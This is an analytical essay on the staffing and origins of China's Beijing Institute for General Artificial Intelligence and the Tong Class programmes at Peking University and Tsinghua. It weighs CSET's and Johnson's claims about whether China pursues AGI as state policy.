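CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, produced the main outside study of BIGAI's staff. It reports that BIGAI has recruited "some 30 top scientists" who studied at leading American and British research universities, several of whom trained under US government programmes, and that BIGAI has premises for a staff of 1,000.

### What CSET's figures mean

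CSET worked from publicly available material. In the introduction to its *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, it says this material had begun to give insight into the institute's organisation and staffing. The method suits a young institute, which has to publicise its people and plans to attract more recruits. But BIGAI has good reason to advertise its most impressive scientists and no reason to name those who turned it down or left.

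The figure of 1,000 is the capacity of the premises, not the number of people who worked there, and no headcount for BIGAI's first two years has been found. CSET expected the staff to include "elite students" as well as scientists from Chinese universities and abroad, so some of the desks may have been for non-employees.

The thirty scientists CSET counted are actual people, but they are probably not the first intake. CSET's summary of the study mentions Zhu's comparison of his project with China's nuclear and satellite programmes, which he made in a public proposal in March 2023. If CSET was referring to that proposal, its count dates from more than two years after the founding. The count also excludes anyone who studied only in China, so it doesn't give the full size of the research team.

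CSET's summaries refer to scientists "trained under U.S. government programs" without naming them. Hangxin Liu, who leads BIGAI's Robotics Lab, fits the description, and Liu's career suggests that the phrase may refer to ordinary doctoral study on government-funded research rather than enrolment in a special scheme. Liu graduated from Virginia Tech in 2016 and then took a doctorate at Zhu's UCLA centre, where two DARPA programmes and two from the Office of Naval Research supported the work. American engineering departments often pay doctoral students out of their professors' grants.

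### The recruits with dates

The two early recruits who give dates for their time at BIGAI were interns. Jiangyong Huang has been a research intern there since 2021 and later worked as a teaching assistant at Peking University. Jiang, who had a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering from UCLA, was a robotics intern from July to October 2021.

Jiang's project was to plan smooth, collision-free paths for cooperating robots. It very probably led to a 2022 paper by Liu, Yuhong Jiang and two others, in which two robots gather scattered objects with a net strung between them. If so, BIGAI had a working robotics group within a year of its founding.

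The senior staff's joining dates are harder to establish. Liu gives no date, and neither does Siyuan Huang, a research scientist who directs BIGAI's centre for embodied AI and robotics. Huang defended a UCLA doctoral thesis in June 2021 and was teaching a computer vision course with Zhu at Peking University by autumn 2022. Huang probably joined BIGAI between those dates, but could have joined before finishing the thesis.

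Siyuan Huang had studied in Tsinghua's automation department before going to UCLA, and had interned at DeepMind and at Facebook's Reality Lab. BIGAI would want to attract people with this background, which combines a degree from a top Chinese university, an American doctorate and some experience in a company laboratory. But Huang was also very early in research, so CSET's "top scientists" may include people who had only just finished their training.

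### How many came from Zhu's group at UCLA

At least two BIGAI researchers, Liu and Siyuan Huang, had worked with Zhu at UCLA. *Dark, Beyond Deep*, his group's 2020 paper, lists both among its twelve authors.

Its first author, Yixin Zhu, also moved to Beijing, but joined Peking University. According to the university's *Yixin Zhu*, he completed his doctorate under Zhu Songchun in 2018 and is now an assistant professor at the university's AI institute. The university also lists him as assistant to the institute's dean and as the teacher in charge of the Tong Class students who entered in 2021. So at least four of the twelve authors, including Zhu Songchun, ended up in Beijing, and three of them hold posts at BIGAI.

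The size of the UCLA contingent therefore depends partly on who is counted. Yixin Zhu is one of Zhu Songchun's former students in Beijing but not one of BIGAI's own recruits, though he has written many papers with its researchers. The real total from UCLA could be well above two, since CSET's summaries don't break down the thirty scientists by university.

Counting researchers from publications is also risky because many share names. The computer science bibliography dblp lists BIGAI's Siyuan Huang as *Siyuan Huang 0001*, separately from at least three others with the same name, two of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

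Researchers sometimes brought their projects with them to BIGAI. In 2017 Liu and colleagues at UCLA built a glove that recorded the pose of a person's hand and the force it applied, and used such measurements to teach a robot to open medicine bottles. Liu and Zhu published a reconfigurable version of the glove in 2023. It can also record how someone grasps objects in virtual reality, which suits BIGAI's practice of training agents in simulated worlds.

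### The student route

In the spring of 2021 Zhu told Peking University that building an AI research force only by recruiting from abroad would be very difficult, and that China had to train its own best students. While he was in the United States, he had admitted many graduates of Peking University and Tsinghua. He judged from their transcripts that AI made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of a typical course of study, and that this part often focused on fashionable topics.

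His answer was the Tong Class (通班) at both universities. The character *tong* comes from the Chinese term for AGI, and the university also uses it to stand for three aims: a broad general education, a grasp of all the main branches of AI, and the ability to apply AI in different industries.

Peking University recruited its first students quickly. Its teachers began designing the curriculum in October 2020, Zhu gave a first lecture to students in late November, and a recruitment meeting followed in December. By late January 2021 the university had admitted 26 students, and teaching began that spring. The students were already undergraduates at Yuanpei College, which lets students choose their own subjects, so the university didn't have to wait for new entrance examinations.

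The plan included seven core AI courses, four that combined AI with the arts, humanities and social sciences, and three practical courses. One student told the university that he had become interested in AI at school after coming across an essay by Zhu. Another had meant to study mathematics and joined because AI seemed to involve a lot of it.

Tsinghua started recruiting on 14 April 2021, when Zhu presented its version of the class to students there. The university planned to select 30 students. Automation students choose a specialism in the second term of their first year, and students from other departments could apply to transfer.

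BIGAI was part of the programme from the beginning. Wang Yizhou, who ran the Peking class's research projects, said the university had used BIGAI's research platform to design topics for the students. Students could pick one or propose their own, and worked with academic supervisors and their graduate students. The head of Tsinghua's automation department expected students from both universities to work together at BIGAI.

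In the same account, however, Zhu held up two thick booklets, the Peking curriculum and a research plan for AGI, and said he had been preparing to establish (筹建) BIGAI to carry out the plan with the two universities. The Chinese verb usually refers to work done before an organisation is fully running. Peking University had therefore admitted its first Tong Class students before the earliest dated internship at BIGAI, and possibly before BIGAI had many permanent staff.

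The Tong Class could supply BIGAI with interns early on but few graduates, because students who entered university in 2020 would normally finish in 2024. BIGAI now advertises a path "from the Tong Class to the institute" and features several of these students in its brochure, including a member of the first Peking class who spent a year at the institute as an intern. It also reports in the brochure that two of the four undergraduates among Peking University's ten students of the year had been BIGAI interns. The institute selected these examples itself, and it gives no figure for how many Tong Class graduates it has hired.

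A joint doctoral programme with other universities followed in 2023. In an undated job advertisement, *Advancing Towards Artificial General Intelligence*, BIGAI says it helps supervise "hundreds of PhD students annually". Some of these students could occupy much of a building for 1,000 people without being on BIGAI's payroll.

### What the analysts infer about the state

CSET calls BIGAI unique among Chinese AI laboratories in openly making AGI its "sole mission". Other Chinese researchers were also interested in AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huang Tiejun, BAAI's first dean, names three routes to it: models that learn from huge amounts of data, agents that learn through a body, and imitation of the brain. BIGAI differed by putting the goal in its name and professing no other. Such openness has since become more common. Johnson quotes the head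 of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, as saying in 2025 that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* makes the bigger claim that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", and cites the country's peer-reviewed research as evidence. Papers are good evidence of what scientists are working on, but weaker evidence of who decided they should, since researchers all over the world study reasoning and common sense without a government telling them to.

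Johnson tries to fill in the missing policy record by tracing the goal of general AI to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for theory on "data-driven general artificial intelligence" and for systems with a strong ability to generalise. In October 2018 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Politburo that scientists should explore AI's uncharted frontiers. In Johnson's account, BIGAI came next, as the institution with which Beijing began to make a distant aim explicit.

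The early part of this case is weak. In machine learning, generalisation usually means handling examples that were not in the training data, a routine aim even for a program that only recognises faces. The phrase about general AI theory is better evidence, but it names one research topic in a long national plan. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 but argues that the speech presupposed the ambition, though a leader who had never heard of AGI could have given much the same speech.

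Translation adds to the difficulty, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which covers any model with many uses. Beijing's 2023 measures under that heading included exploring new paths to AGI, but they also covered shared computing power, training data and large models for medicine, finance and government. That December, a competition in "general artificial intelligence" applications in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 enterprises, which were probably not all trying to build a machine with human-level abilities. BIGAI is a much clearer case because its stated aim is to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities.

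Johnson disagrees with commentators who think Beijing mainly wants to spread practical AI through the economy. He argues that the government also wants frontier research, and that successful applications pay for that research and make it politically popular. That is plausible, but his reading of the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" plan goes further than his evidence. He says the plan "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark, but the passages he quotes are about agents, foundation models and their uses, and none of them mentions AGI.

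The best evidence against a central AGI programme in BIGAI's early years is an appeal Zhu made in March 2023. He was then a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body whose members can submit proposals but cannot make law. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* reports that he urged China to raise AGI to the level of "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the state programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The phrase still stands for a national effort with the country's best scientists and almost unlimited political support.

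Zhu wanted the central government to plan groups of research centres, companies and investment funds under Chinese control. He cited Microsoft's billions for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and more than two billion dollars that he said the United States had put into university laboratories working on AGI. He also said that many Chinese experts had considered AGI unreachable only six months earlier. He hoped to "attract the attention of the country", which suggests that he was not already running a top national priority.

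Others at the same meetings also described a lack of coordination. Kou Gang, a big data professor, complained that China's computing centres worked largely on their own and that the institutions building large models copied one another and competed more than they cooperated.

Writers have sometimes taken Zhu's comparison of AGI with nuclear weapons out of context. *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, a *Newsweek* investigation (Tatlow 2023), presents it as a statement about military importance. In ChinaTalk's translation, Zhu calls AGI's influence equivalent to that of an atomic bomb "in the field of information technology", and he expects it to disrupt industry and the way society is governed as well as the armed forces. He saw a military side to AGI, but he was mostly arguing about national power and money.

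Zhu Songchun was making the national argument for AGI well before 2023. In his spring 2021 interview with Peking University, he called AGI a "main battlefield" that China had to contest for security and economic growth, and said his research plan had strong support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city leaders. This is fairly good evidence that officials backed the plan within months of his return, though it does not show that they had given it the priority he was still asking for in 2023.

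The central government has paid more attention since then. Hannas and colleagues trace official support for embodied AI back to 2023, and note that Premier Li Qiang first included it among a handful of favoured technologies in his March 2025 report to the legislature. Between them, they and Johnson list dozens of plans, guidelines, competitions and research centres from several ministries and many local governments, but none is the single national AGI programme, modelled on the atomic bomb project, that Zhu proposed.
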